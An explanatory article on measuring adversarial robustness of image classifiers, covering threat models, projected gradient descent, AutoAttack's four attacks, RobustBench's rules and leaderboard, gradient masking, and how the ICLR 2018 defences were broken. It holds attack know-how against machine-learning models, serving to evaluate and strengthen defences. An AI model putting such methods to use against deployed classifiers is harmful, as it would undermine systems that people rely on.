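# Measuring adversarial robustness: standard benchmarks and adaptive attacks

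## What adversarial robustness is and why an attack can only bound it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "ship" or "frog". Nearly all image classifiers are now neural networks, which calculate the label using numbers (the parameters) learned from labelled pictures. Adversarial robustness is how well such a model keeps working when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Research grew rapidly from around 2013, after researchers discovered that networks with excellent test scores mislabel pictures after changes too small for a person to see. An *adversarial example* is an altered input that stays within stated limits of the original and that the model gets wrong.

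Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the best-known early demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They changed the pixel values of a photograph by the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The change was imperceptible, but GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, gave the picture a different label. They explained this using a model that computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. If every pixel value moves by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no single value moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size changes the score far less because its effects on the score mostly cancel out.

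### The threat model

"Too small to see" is too vague to measure, so researchers fix the rules in advance. A *threat model* states what the attacker may change, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say it should specify the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Without a threat model, they argue, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to falsify.

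The attacker's goal may be a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label (an untargeted one). The capability is usually a *perturbation bound*, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to an input. A common choice is ε = 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this bound lets each value change by at most 8 levels. A value of 100, for example, can become anything from 92 to 108. The attacker may change all the values at once, and a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels with three colours each). If δ is the list of changes, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no entry of δ is larger than ε in size. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary models, draws on 98 published CIFAR-10 networks with scores at this setting.

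Real attackers aren't limited to such a bound. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think a model that fails within such a small region will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

A *white-box* attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters and how any defence works. A *black-box* attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs, perhaps with a limit on the number of queries. Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The defence can still have small secrets, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input. A white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can, so robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box attackers.

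### Robust accuracy is a worst case

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. For a model f and n test images x₁, …, xₙ with correct labels y₁, …, yₙ, the true value is

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

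The bracket is worth 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. The minimum runs over every allowed change, so one bad change anywhere in the region costs the image its point. (The altered picture must also remain a valid picture, with no value below 0 or above 1.)

Some authors report the *attack success rate* instead. For classifiers, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) counts it over only the images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Robust accuracy is then clean accuracy times (one minus the success rate). For example, a well-known CIFAR-10 network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) has a clean accuracy of 87.14%. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces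 AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, and reports a robust accuracy of 44.04% for this network. The attack success rate was therefore about 50%.

Robust accuracy takes the worst case over changes but averages over images, and the average can hide weaknesses on some of them. Jung and Szyller gave false labels to 1% of the training images, choosing ones that probably lay close to a boundary between two classes. After adversarial training, they checked whether a change within 8/255 could make the network predict the true label. It did for 91.10% of the mislabelled images whose false label the network had learned, while an attack on ordinary images succeeded 36.82% of the time. Robust accuracy on the test set barely moved, so that figure alone would not have revealed the weakness. Because the mislabelling was artificial, we can infer little about everyday inputs from the 91% result.

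### Attacks bound it from above, proofs from below

Nobody can compute that minimum by trying every allowed picture. For a CIFAR-10 picture without very dark or very bright areas, ε = 8/255 leaves 17 possible levels for each of 3,072 values, which makes 17³⁰⁷² allowed pictures, a number with 3,780 digits. Random sampling is also unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in a billion.

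An attack is a smarter search, but it still visits only a tiny part of the region. For each image it returns one altered version, a(xᵢ), and the tester counts how many of those the model gets right:

$$\mathrm{RA}_a(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(a(x_i))=y_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathrm{RA}(f)$$

The inequality holds because a(xᵢ) is one member of the allowed set, and the minimum over a set can't exceed the value at any of its members. A successful attack shows that the model isn't robust on that image, but an attack may fail either because no adversarial example exists or because it missed one. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

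*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) explains how error under an attack differs from ordinary test error. Ordinary test error is an unbiased estimate, and a larger test set brings it closer to the truth. Error under an attack is always biased towards making the model look good, and reducing that bias takes a better attack rather than a larger test set. Uesato and colleagues call the gap between the true and measured risk the model's "obscurity" to that attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same imbalance in terms of work, since a defender has to show that no attack succeeds, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

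A *certificate* is a proof that no allowed change to a given image can alter the model's answer. Interval bound propagation, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) builds on, is one of the simplest ways to get a certificate. It replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε and carries the intervals through the network layer by layer, which gives a lower and an upper limit on each class's score. If the right class's lower limit is above every other class's upper limit, the image is safe. The computed score ranges are wider than the true ones, so many safe images fail this test, and the share that passes is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

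A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein report a network for handwritten digits with a proven lower bound of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. Comparing the two numbers also helps check the proofs, because accuracy under attack can't be lower than certified accuracy if the certificates are right. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), it is higher at every perturbation bound tested. Jung and Szyller note that a single counterexample refutes a certified claim. An attack-based figure already allows for failures, so another adversarial example doesn't refute it, though a better attack can lower it.

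Most image models have no useful lower bound of this kind. Computing a network's exact robustness is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every network. Melis and colleagues add that the networks that best withstand attacks are generally difficult to certify, while networks built for certification are often less accurate on clean images. Most defences therefore have only an upper bound, and how close it is to the true robustness depends on the quality of the attack.

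### Projected gradient descent

The workhorse is *projected gradient descent*, or PGD. It uses the model's *loss*, a number that is high when the model does badly on a picture with a known label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters. PGD leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the picture. Mądry and colleagues write the update as

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

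Here x is the original picture, xᵗ the altered picture after t steps, y the correct label, θ the parameters and 𝒮 the set of allowed changes. The attack often starts from a random point inside the allowed region. It computes the gradient ∇ₓL, a list of slopes showing how fast the loss rises or falls as each pixel value goes up. It keeps only the signs of the slopes and moves every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has left the region. For example, if a pixel value starts at its original 100, with a bound of 8 levels and a step of 2, and the slope stays positive, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would give 110, and the projection returns it to 108. After a set number of steps, the tester checks whether the predicted label has changed. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues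 is the version with a single step of size ε.

*Adversarial training* runs this loop while training the network. PGD or a similar attack makes adversarial examples against the current parameters, and the training step adjusts the parameters to classify them correctly. The aim is a network whose loss stays low even at the worst point of the allowed region.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture has held up fairly well on their own CIFAR-10 network, where AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 47.04% by only three points, but PGD has done much worse on other people's networks.

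### Scoring several attacks at once

A careful tester runs more than one attack and then has to combine the results. For example, two attacks might break different images out of ten that a model classifies correctly.

| | Images broken | Images still right | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A alone | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Attack B alone | 4, 5, 6 | 7 | 70% |
| Either attack | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 | 40% |

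An image must count as broken if any attack succeeds on it, because an attacker can try them all. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy under attack A and 70% under attack B on the same ten images, and the two attacks together break six of them. The model's true robust accuracy on those images is at most 40%, though the separate results suggest at least 60%. The tester should therefore take the minimum over attacks for each image, then average over images. Averaging first gives an equal or higher number.

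In practice the correction is often modest. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of 85.04%. Its accuracy is 56.96% under the one-step attack, 49.12% under 20 steps of PGD, 47.51% under 100 steps and 48.19% under an attack with a different loss. Counting only the images it classifies correctly under all of these attacks, accuracy is 46.05%. AutoAttack lowers it to 44.28%.

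The spread between attacks can be far larger. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks in AutoAttack separately on one defended network and measured robust accuracies of 39.99%, 32.34%, 79.28% and 20.44%. The network's clean accuracy was also 79.28%, so the third attack caused no additional errors. Together, the four attacks reduced accuracy to 18.50%, compared with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%.

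### Gradient masking

An attack can fail to find adversarial examples that exist because the gradients it follows are useless. Suppose the loss is plotted along a single line through the allowed region, with the original image in the middle and a high peak, where the model is wrong, near the right-hand edge. For an ordinary network, the curve rises steadily to the right and PGD climbs it to the peak. If there is a small bump just left of the middle, so that the curve at the image slopes up to the left, PGD climbs the bump and stays there, although the peak is still on the right. A flat stretch around the image also makes PGD miss the peak, since a slope of zero gives no direction. Both are examples of *gradient masking*, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*,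 found sharp curvature of this sort in networks trained only against one-step attacks. Taking a small random step away from the image before computing the gradient made the one-step attack much stronger.

### Adaptive attacks and the gap

That random step is a small example of fitting the attack to the defence. An *adaptive attack* is designed after the defence is fixed, with full knowledge of how it works. A *non-adaptive evaluation* uses attacks not tailored to the defence, such as a fixed ensemble or a stored set of prompts. Carlini and colleagues consider non-adaptive evaluation "of very limited utility", because existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences and may fail on a new one.

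An attacker can usually get around a masked gradient. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), which introduced the term gradient masking, describes training a substitute network to imitate the target's answers, then using the substitute's gradients to attack the target. On one adversarially trained network, a direct one-step attack using the network's own gradients succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples made on the substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. The substitute attack did better with less information, so the direct attack must have been poor. Athalye and colleagues later supplied expectation over transformation (EOT) for attacking random defences and backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for handling steps without a usable derivative.

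The *gap* between the two kinds of test is the difference in measured robust accuracy:

$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{RA}_{\text{non-adaptive}}-\mathrm{RA}_{\text{adaptive}}$$

Both terms are upper bounds, so the non-adaptive figure overstates true robustness by at least the gap. The gap can't be negative if the adaptive score also counts as failures every image that the standard attacks broke. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because either a sound defence or a weak adaptive attack can produce it.

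Large gaps can reverse the ranking of two defences. Uesato and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 defences at a perturbation bound of 8 levels. PixelDefend, which cleans a picture with a generative model before classifying it, scored 75% in its original style of evaluation, and the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 47%. They then used a gradient-free attack that compares the loss at pairs of nearby points. PixelDefend fell below 10%, a gap of more than 65 points, while their bound for the adversarially trained network stayed at about 47%.

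## AutoAttack and RobustBench, the standard measurement

PGD needs a step size, a number of steps and a loss to maximise. Teams proposing a defence used to choose these settings themselves, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to remove that choice. Its settings are the same for every image classifier, so two teams testing the same network should get almost the same result. They recommended it as the minimum test for a new defence and didn't claim it was the strongest possible attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, then adopted it as its standard test.

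### Why plain PGD misjudged models

PGD moves the pixel values by the same amount at every step. If the steps are too large, the attack keeps overshooting the maximum loss. If they are too small, it can run out of steps before it gets there. For example, with a bound of 8 levels and a step of 0.05 levels, 100 steps move a value by at most 5 levels. Running PGD for longer does not reliably fix either problem. Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes on adversarially trained networks. The loss stopped rising early except with very small steps, and at every step size it ended lower than with their own method.

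The usual loss causes a second problem. A classifier's last layer gives each class a raw score, called a *logit*. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the picture x is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When p_y, the probability of the correct class, is close to 1, every other probability is close to 0, so every term in the gradient nearly vanishes. Multiplying all the logits by 100 pushes the probabilities toward these extremes without changing any predictions, because the order of the classes stays the same.

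Suppose a picture has logits 4, 2, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct.

| Logits | Total probability of the wrong classes | Cross-entropy gradient in 32-bit arithmetic | Ratio loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 1, 0 | 0.169 | usable | −0.667 |
| 40, 20, 10, 0 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | tiny, and the correct class's term is lost | −0.667 |
| 400, 200, 100, 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | exactly zero | −0.667 |

PGD uses only the signs of the slopes, so a small gradient does no harm unless it is rounded to zero. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so in the last row the computer rounds every wrong class's probability to 0 and the right one's to 1. Every slope is then exactly zero, and PGD doesn't move from its starting point.

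The last column shows the loss that Croce and Hein proposed instead, the difference-of-logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-z_y}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here w is the highest logit of any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are the highest and third-highest logits overall. In the example the loss is (2 − 4)/(4 − 1), or −2/3. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/300, the same number. The constant cancels for every picture, so the slopes don't change either. Adding a constant to all the logits also has no effect, because it cancels too. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and is positive only when it is wrong.

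Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, and that PGD was ineffective against it. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack far more successful. In the full test, the network's accuracy fell from 81.30% on clean images to 79.67% under a cross-entropy attack and 41.16% under an attack using the ratio loss.

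The loss seems to matter more than the step size. With cross-entropy loss, the fixed-step version of PGD that most often did best reduced average robust accuracy to 54.84% across 43 networks. Croce and Hein's automatic step sizes lowered this to 54.00%, and then switching to the ratio loss lowered it to 48.53%. An older loss, the highest wrong-class logit minus the correct-class logit, did nearly as well on average (49.46%), but on individual networks it was up to 21 points worse than the ratio loss and never more than 5 points better.

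### The four attacks

AutoAttack combines two automatic versions of PGD with two attacks that search differently.

| Attack | How it searches | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | climbs the loss towards any wrong label | 100 iterations |
| Targeted APGD with the ratio loss | climbs towards one chosen wrong label at a time | 100 iterations for each of 9 labels |
| Targeted FAB | looks for the smallest change that alters the label | 100 iterations for each of 9 labels |
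| Square Attack | tries random changes, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

APGD (Auto-PGD) starts with a step size of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole allowed region. It checks its progress at preset checkpoints, which in a 100-iteration run come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size didn't change at the previous checkpoint and the highest loss found hasn't improved since then. After halving, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far.

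For example, with a bound of 8 levels, the first step is 16 levels. If only 12 of the first 22 steps (55%) raise the loss, the step size falls to 8. If 16 of the next 19 raise it, the step size stays at 8. Each update also carries over some of the previous movement, which smooths the path. The checkpoints scale with the iteration budget, so a run of 1,000 iterations explores for 220 before its first check.

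With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 networks. It did worse mainly on defences with masked gradients, where a fixed step size of 2ε happened to work best.

The second attack picks a wrong class t and tries to raise its logit above that of the correct class. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the attack tries them all. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it tries the nine with the highest scores. The loss needs a small change, in which s₄ is the fourth-highest logit:

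$$\mathrm{DLR}_t=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac12\,(s_3+s_4)}$$

With the original denominator, the loss would equal −1 everywhere near the picture if t were the third-ranked class, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. Targeting can greatly lower the measured accuracy. On one CIFAR-10 network, the untargeted version left 48.41% accuracy even with five random restarts, while the targeted version left 35.93%. An untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, which may not be the one with the nearest adversarial example.

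FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat, moves the picture towards it, and repeats. AutoAttack counts a success if the change is within the bound. FAB takes gradients of the logits directly, so the vanishing softmax probabilities don't affect it. Square Attack needs only the network's output scores, so it can succeed where the gradients are useless. It changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps the changes that help the attack.

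The attacks run in order, each only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. On the project page for *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrate the first two steps on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 correctly. APGD with cross-entropy broke 19 of those, and APGD with an untargeted ratio loss broke one of the remaining 27. That left 26 correct, or 52%, compared with 58% under an off-the-shelf PGD attack.

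### What the 2020 re-evaluation found

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 deterministic networks from recent defence papers. They measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in every case but one. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for 8. In the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, which came from an attack that used much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

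The comparison is not exact, because some of the original papers used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some of the networks from the original code. These differences could account for about one percentage point, but hardly for 30.

The new figures also changed which defences looked best. Adversarial interpolation training had a published robust accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Under AutoAttack it scored 36.45%, below the 44.04% for their network. Nearly all the defences that held up best were variants of adversarial training, some with extra training data.

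These results complicate the case for adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues are right that a fixed attack can fail on a new defence, but people who propose defences often test them badly even when they try to follow the published advice. Here a fixed attack was nearly always a better test than the one in the original paper. AutoAttack is therefore a good check on careless testing, but it doesn't show how many of the surviving defences a determined attacker would break.

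#### Why one attack isn't enough

A network by Pang and colleagues shows the danger of relying on one attack. Its clean accuracy was 93.52%. Its accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy was 89.48%, which would have made it by far the most robust CIFAR-10 network in the study. FAB and targeted APGD with the ratio loss each reduced its accuracy to 0.00%, while Square Attack reduced it to 35.82%. The published robust accuracy was 31.4%.

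The most dependable component was targeted APGD with the ratio loss. It lowered the published figure for 45 of the 49 networks, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for APGD with cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. It was never more than 12 points behind the best component on any network, while FAB was up to 59 points behind, Square Attack up to 70 and APGD with cross-entropy up to 89.

On well-behaved networks, the other three attacks add little. For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 in the study, they lowered the result of targeted APGD by at most 0.24 points. They matter more on unusual networks and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where Square Attack lowered the published figure for all nine networks. The extra attacks are useful because a tester can't know in advance whether a new defence will behave like an adversarially trained network or like the one from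 Pang and colleagues.

### The version for random defences

Some defences make random choices each time they process a picture, so the same input can give different gradients and even different labels. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at the same picture before each APGD step, a technique known as EOT. They modified Square Attack to keep a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs of the network. Since each query then took 20 times as many runs, they cut the attack from 5,000 iterations to 1,000. They left out FAB because it stops at the boundary between two classes, where a little randomness can undo the attack.

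They scored each defence by its average accuracy over five runs. This is more lenient than counting a picture as broken if the defence misclassifies it in any run. All nine results were still lower than the published ones, seven of them by more than 10 points. A defence by Yang and colleagues, combined with adversarial training, fell from 52.8% to 26.3%.

JEM-10 had the largest drop in robust accuracy, from 47.6% to 9.92%. JEM, by Grathwohl and colleagues, is a classifier that also learns which pictures are likely. JEM-10 takes ten noisy steps that move the input towards a likelier picture before classifying it, while JEM-0 skips these steps. The ten steps raised robust accuracy by 27.8 points in the published figures, from 19.8% to 47.6%, but by less than 4 points in Croce and Hein's test, from 6.36% to 9.92%.

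Croce and Hein made the adversarial examples on JEM-0, without averaging gradients, and reused them to attack JEM-10. An attack that accounted for JEM-10's ten noisy steps might well have lowered the model's score further.

### RobustBench and its rules

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) turned the re-evaluation into a permanent leaderboard. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on outsiders to submit attacks on published defences, and too few did. RobustBench first runs AutoAttack on every entry, then accepts results from stronger attacks submitted by anyone. It has separate rankings for different image datasets and threat models, including ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 4/255 on ImageNet.

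AutoAttack is reliable only on certain kinds of network, so the leaderboard excludes three kinds of defence:

- **Defences with zero gradients.** A defence that rounds pixel values to a few coarse levels has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Gradient-free attacks still work but are weaker. BPDA can also help, but someone has to design a stand-in for each defence, which is hard to standardise.
- **Random defences.** Averaging gradients often works, but not always. The label can also vary between runs, so even the definition of robust accuracy is different.
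- **Defences that optimise at test time.** Some defences solve an optimisation problem for each picture before answering. Computing gradients through that process is difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues admit that these rules could bias the leaderboard, since a defence may break one of them and still be good. They chose reliable scores over openness, and promised to relax the rules if someone developed a dependable standard test for the excluded kinds of defence. The project page still listed all three rules in 2026. A high position therefore shows that a network is among the best of the kind AutoAttack can test.

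A new RobustBench entry needs a public paper and a copy of the trained network so that the organisers can repeat the test. If they don't have a copy, they may temporarily list the network as unverified.

#### The warning flag

AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 pictures in a test set of 10,000) beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. Square Attack uses much less information than the other three attacks, so if it finds many adversarial examples that they missed, something is probably wrong with the gradients.

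The rule came from k-Winners-Take-All, the defence mentioned earlier that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack instead of the published 52.4%. Square Attack removed more than 10 of those points after the gradient attacks had finished. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack had therefore exposed most of the overestimate, and the large drop from Square Attack showed that 18.50% was still too high.

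### The current scores

The highest-ranked CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2026 is a network by Bartoldson and colleagues from 2024. Its clean accuracy is 93.68% and its robust accuracy is 73.71%, almost 30 points above the robust accuracy of the network by Mądry and colleagues. Much of the recent progress came from more data. Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

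MIMIR Swin-L has the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet in the 2026 RobustBench leaderboard (Croce et al.), at 59.68%, followed by a model at 59.56%. If both were tested on 5,000 images, the number used in RobustBench's ImageNet example, MIMIR Swin-L classified only six more images correctly under attack.

The leaderboard is missing some results. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, more than 11 points above the top entry. Its network has one billion parameters and was trained on a dataset of one billion images. Submissions have also slowed, and *VanillaBench*, from July 2026, found no entry newer than 2024.

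RobustBench lists clean accuracy alongside robust accuracy but gives little idea of how much clean accuracy a network loses by being made robust. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, *VanillaBench* found that robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same design. On ImageNet the difference was 8.5 points. However, ordinary networks usually have no robustness. The standard CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

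### The "best known" column

RobustBench lists each network's AutoAttack score and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported for it, and ranks the networks by that lowest figure. If an adaptive attack reduces a network's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the network moves down the ranking.

Of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench, 16 have a best-known score below their AutoAttack score. For 12 of these, the difference is less than 0.4 points. The other four are k-Winners-Take-All, a defence using a "neural ODE" block, and two networks that use MeanSparse. MeanSparse is added to an adversarially trained network and removes small deviations of the network's internal values from their average. The neural ODE defence also builds on an existing robust network.

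This lets readers check whether the additions helped. The table includes a MeanSparse network from RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a dataset of pictures in 100 classes.

| Addition | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
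| MeanSparse on WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block on WideResNet-70-16 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the defended network does better than the original against AutoAttack but slightly worse against the stronger attack. Both of the stronger attacks used ordinary methods. For MeanSparse, the attack was APGD with BPDA. For the neural ODE defence, the tester made adversarial examples on the original network and reused them against the defended one. The apparent gains of one to five points probably hold only against AutoAttack.

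RobustBench flags the k-Winners-Take-All and neural ODE entries as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse ones. An operation can disrupt the gradients enough to add a point or two to the score without making Square Attack more effective than the gradient-based attacks. Many new papers claim gains of that size.

The ranking depends on which accuracy column is used. *VanillaBench* took its scores from the AutoAttack column, so it names MeanSparse networks as the most robust on both CIFAR-10 (75.28%) and ImageNet (62.12%). Neither ranks first by best-known accuracy, and the ImageNet network drops to third, with 58.92%.

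For the remaining 82 CIFAR-10 networks, the two columns agree. This may mean that adaptive attacks failed or that nobody tried any, and the leaderboard doesn't show which.

### How good is AutoAttack on the networks it suits?

One CIFAR-10 entry was trained for certification, which allows a direct check of AutoAttack. The entry's proven robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, and AutoAttack measures 32.64%, so AutoAttack overestimates its robustness by at most 0.4 percentage points. The network is small and has a clean accuracy of only 44.73%, so the result may not carry over to the top-ranked entries.

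Newer attacks have also lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks only slightly. MALT, a 2024 attack, lowered the top CIFAR-100 score from 42.67% to 42.66% and another from 38.83% to 38.77%. Croce and colleagues said they would replace AutoAttack if another attack with no settings to tune consistently beat it at a similar computational budget. The leaderboard still uses AutoAttack, and improvements this small give little reason to switch.

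Researchers with less computing power sometimes run a reduced version of AutoAttack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and tests on a fixed quarter of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images. Its scores are about half a point higher than those on RobustBench. With 2,500 images out of 10,000 and a robust accuracy near 70%, chance typically moves a score by about 0.8 points, so we can't tell from this difference whether omitting FAB mattered. The reduced version can reveal a broken defence, but it is too imprecise to rank two networks half a point apart.

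Attacks were hard to compare because new ones were mostly tested on the same two or three well-known networks, where attacks have almost no room left to improve. On the network of Mądry and colleagues, the best and second-best attacks in 2021 differed by 0.03 points. *AttackBench* (2024) runs gradient-based attacks under the same conditions on a varied set of robust and non-robust networks. It ranks the attacks by how small a change they need to fool a network and how few queries they use.

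### Curves in place of a single bound

Looking for the smallest change leads to a fuller way of reporting robustness. Suppose rᵢ is the size of the smallest change that makes the network get image i wrong, with rᵢ = 0 if it is wrong already. Robust accuracy at any bound is then the share of images that need a larger change:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\,[\,r_i>\varepsilon\,]$$

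Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls. APGD has to run again for each ε, while an attack such as FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, estimates the whole curve in one run.

The curve can show differences between networks that don't appear at a single bound. Suppose five images need changes of 2, 5, 9, 10 and 12 levels to fool network A, and 6, 6, 7, 7 and 7 levels to fool network B. With a bound of 8 levels, A scores 60% and B scores 0%. With a bound of 4, A scores 80% and B scores 100%. A leaderboard fixed at 8/255 would list B as having no robustness, even though both networks resist small changes fairly well.

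JEM-10 shows how much the bound matters. Its clean accuracy is about 91%, and in Croce and Hein's test it scored 47.97% at 4/255 and 9.92% at 8/255. The leaderboard's single bound isn't quite uniform, since seven CIFAR-10 entries use ε = 0.031, or about 7.9/255.

The values of rᵢ still come from an attack, so a defence that masks its gradients can make the whole curve too high.

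## The ICLR 2018 defences and obfuscated gradients

RobustBench excludes defences with zero gradients, random choices or an optimisation loop. All three were common among the defences presented in 2018 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Athalye and colleagues counted thirteen defence papers there, nine of which claimed robustness against white-box attackers without proving it. They attacked all nine under each paper's own threat model. They found that seven relied on what they called *obfuscated gradients*, and broke six of these completely and one partly.

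Obfuscated gradients are a kind of gradient masking that comes from a component the designers added to the defence, not from something the network learned in training.

| Defence | What it does | Gradient problem | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | shattered | 0% |
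| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | flags inputs by their distance from other examples | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off random parts of the network | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | changes the picture's size and position at random | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves pixels to likelier values | vanishing | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | swaps the picture for a similar generated one | vanishing | 55% |
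| Adversarial training | trains on PGD examples | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | trains on examples made against an earlier network | none | 15% |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the papers used different datasets and bounds. Defense-GAN's 55%, for example, was measured on handwritten digits, which are much easier than photographs.

Most of the defence papers took testing seriously. About half of a typical paper was evaluation, and each paper argued that its method withstood adaptive white-box attacks. Those attacks had failed, but usually because they relied on bad gradients. The LID paper offered its method as a way to study adversarial examples rather than as a defence. Athalye and colleagues beat it without adapting their attack to the detector. They attacked only the classifier, aiming for high-confidence wrong labels, and the detector passed 97% of the results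 as genuine, compared with 98% of unaltered pictures.

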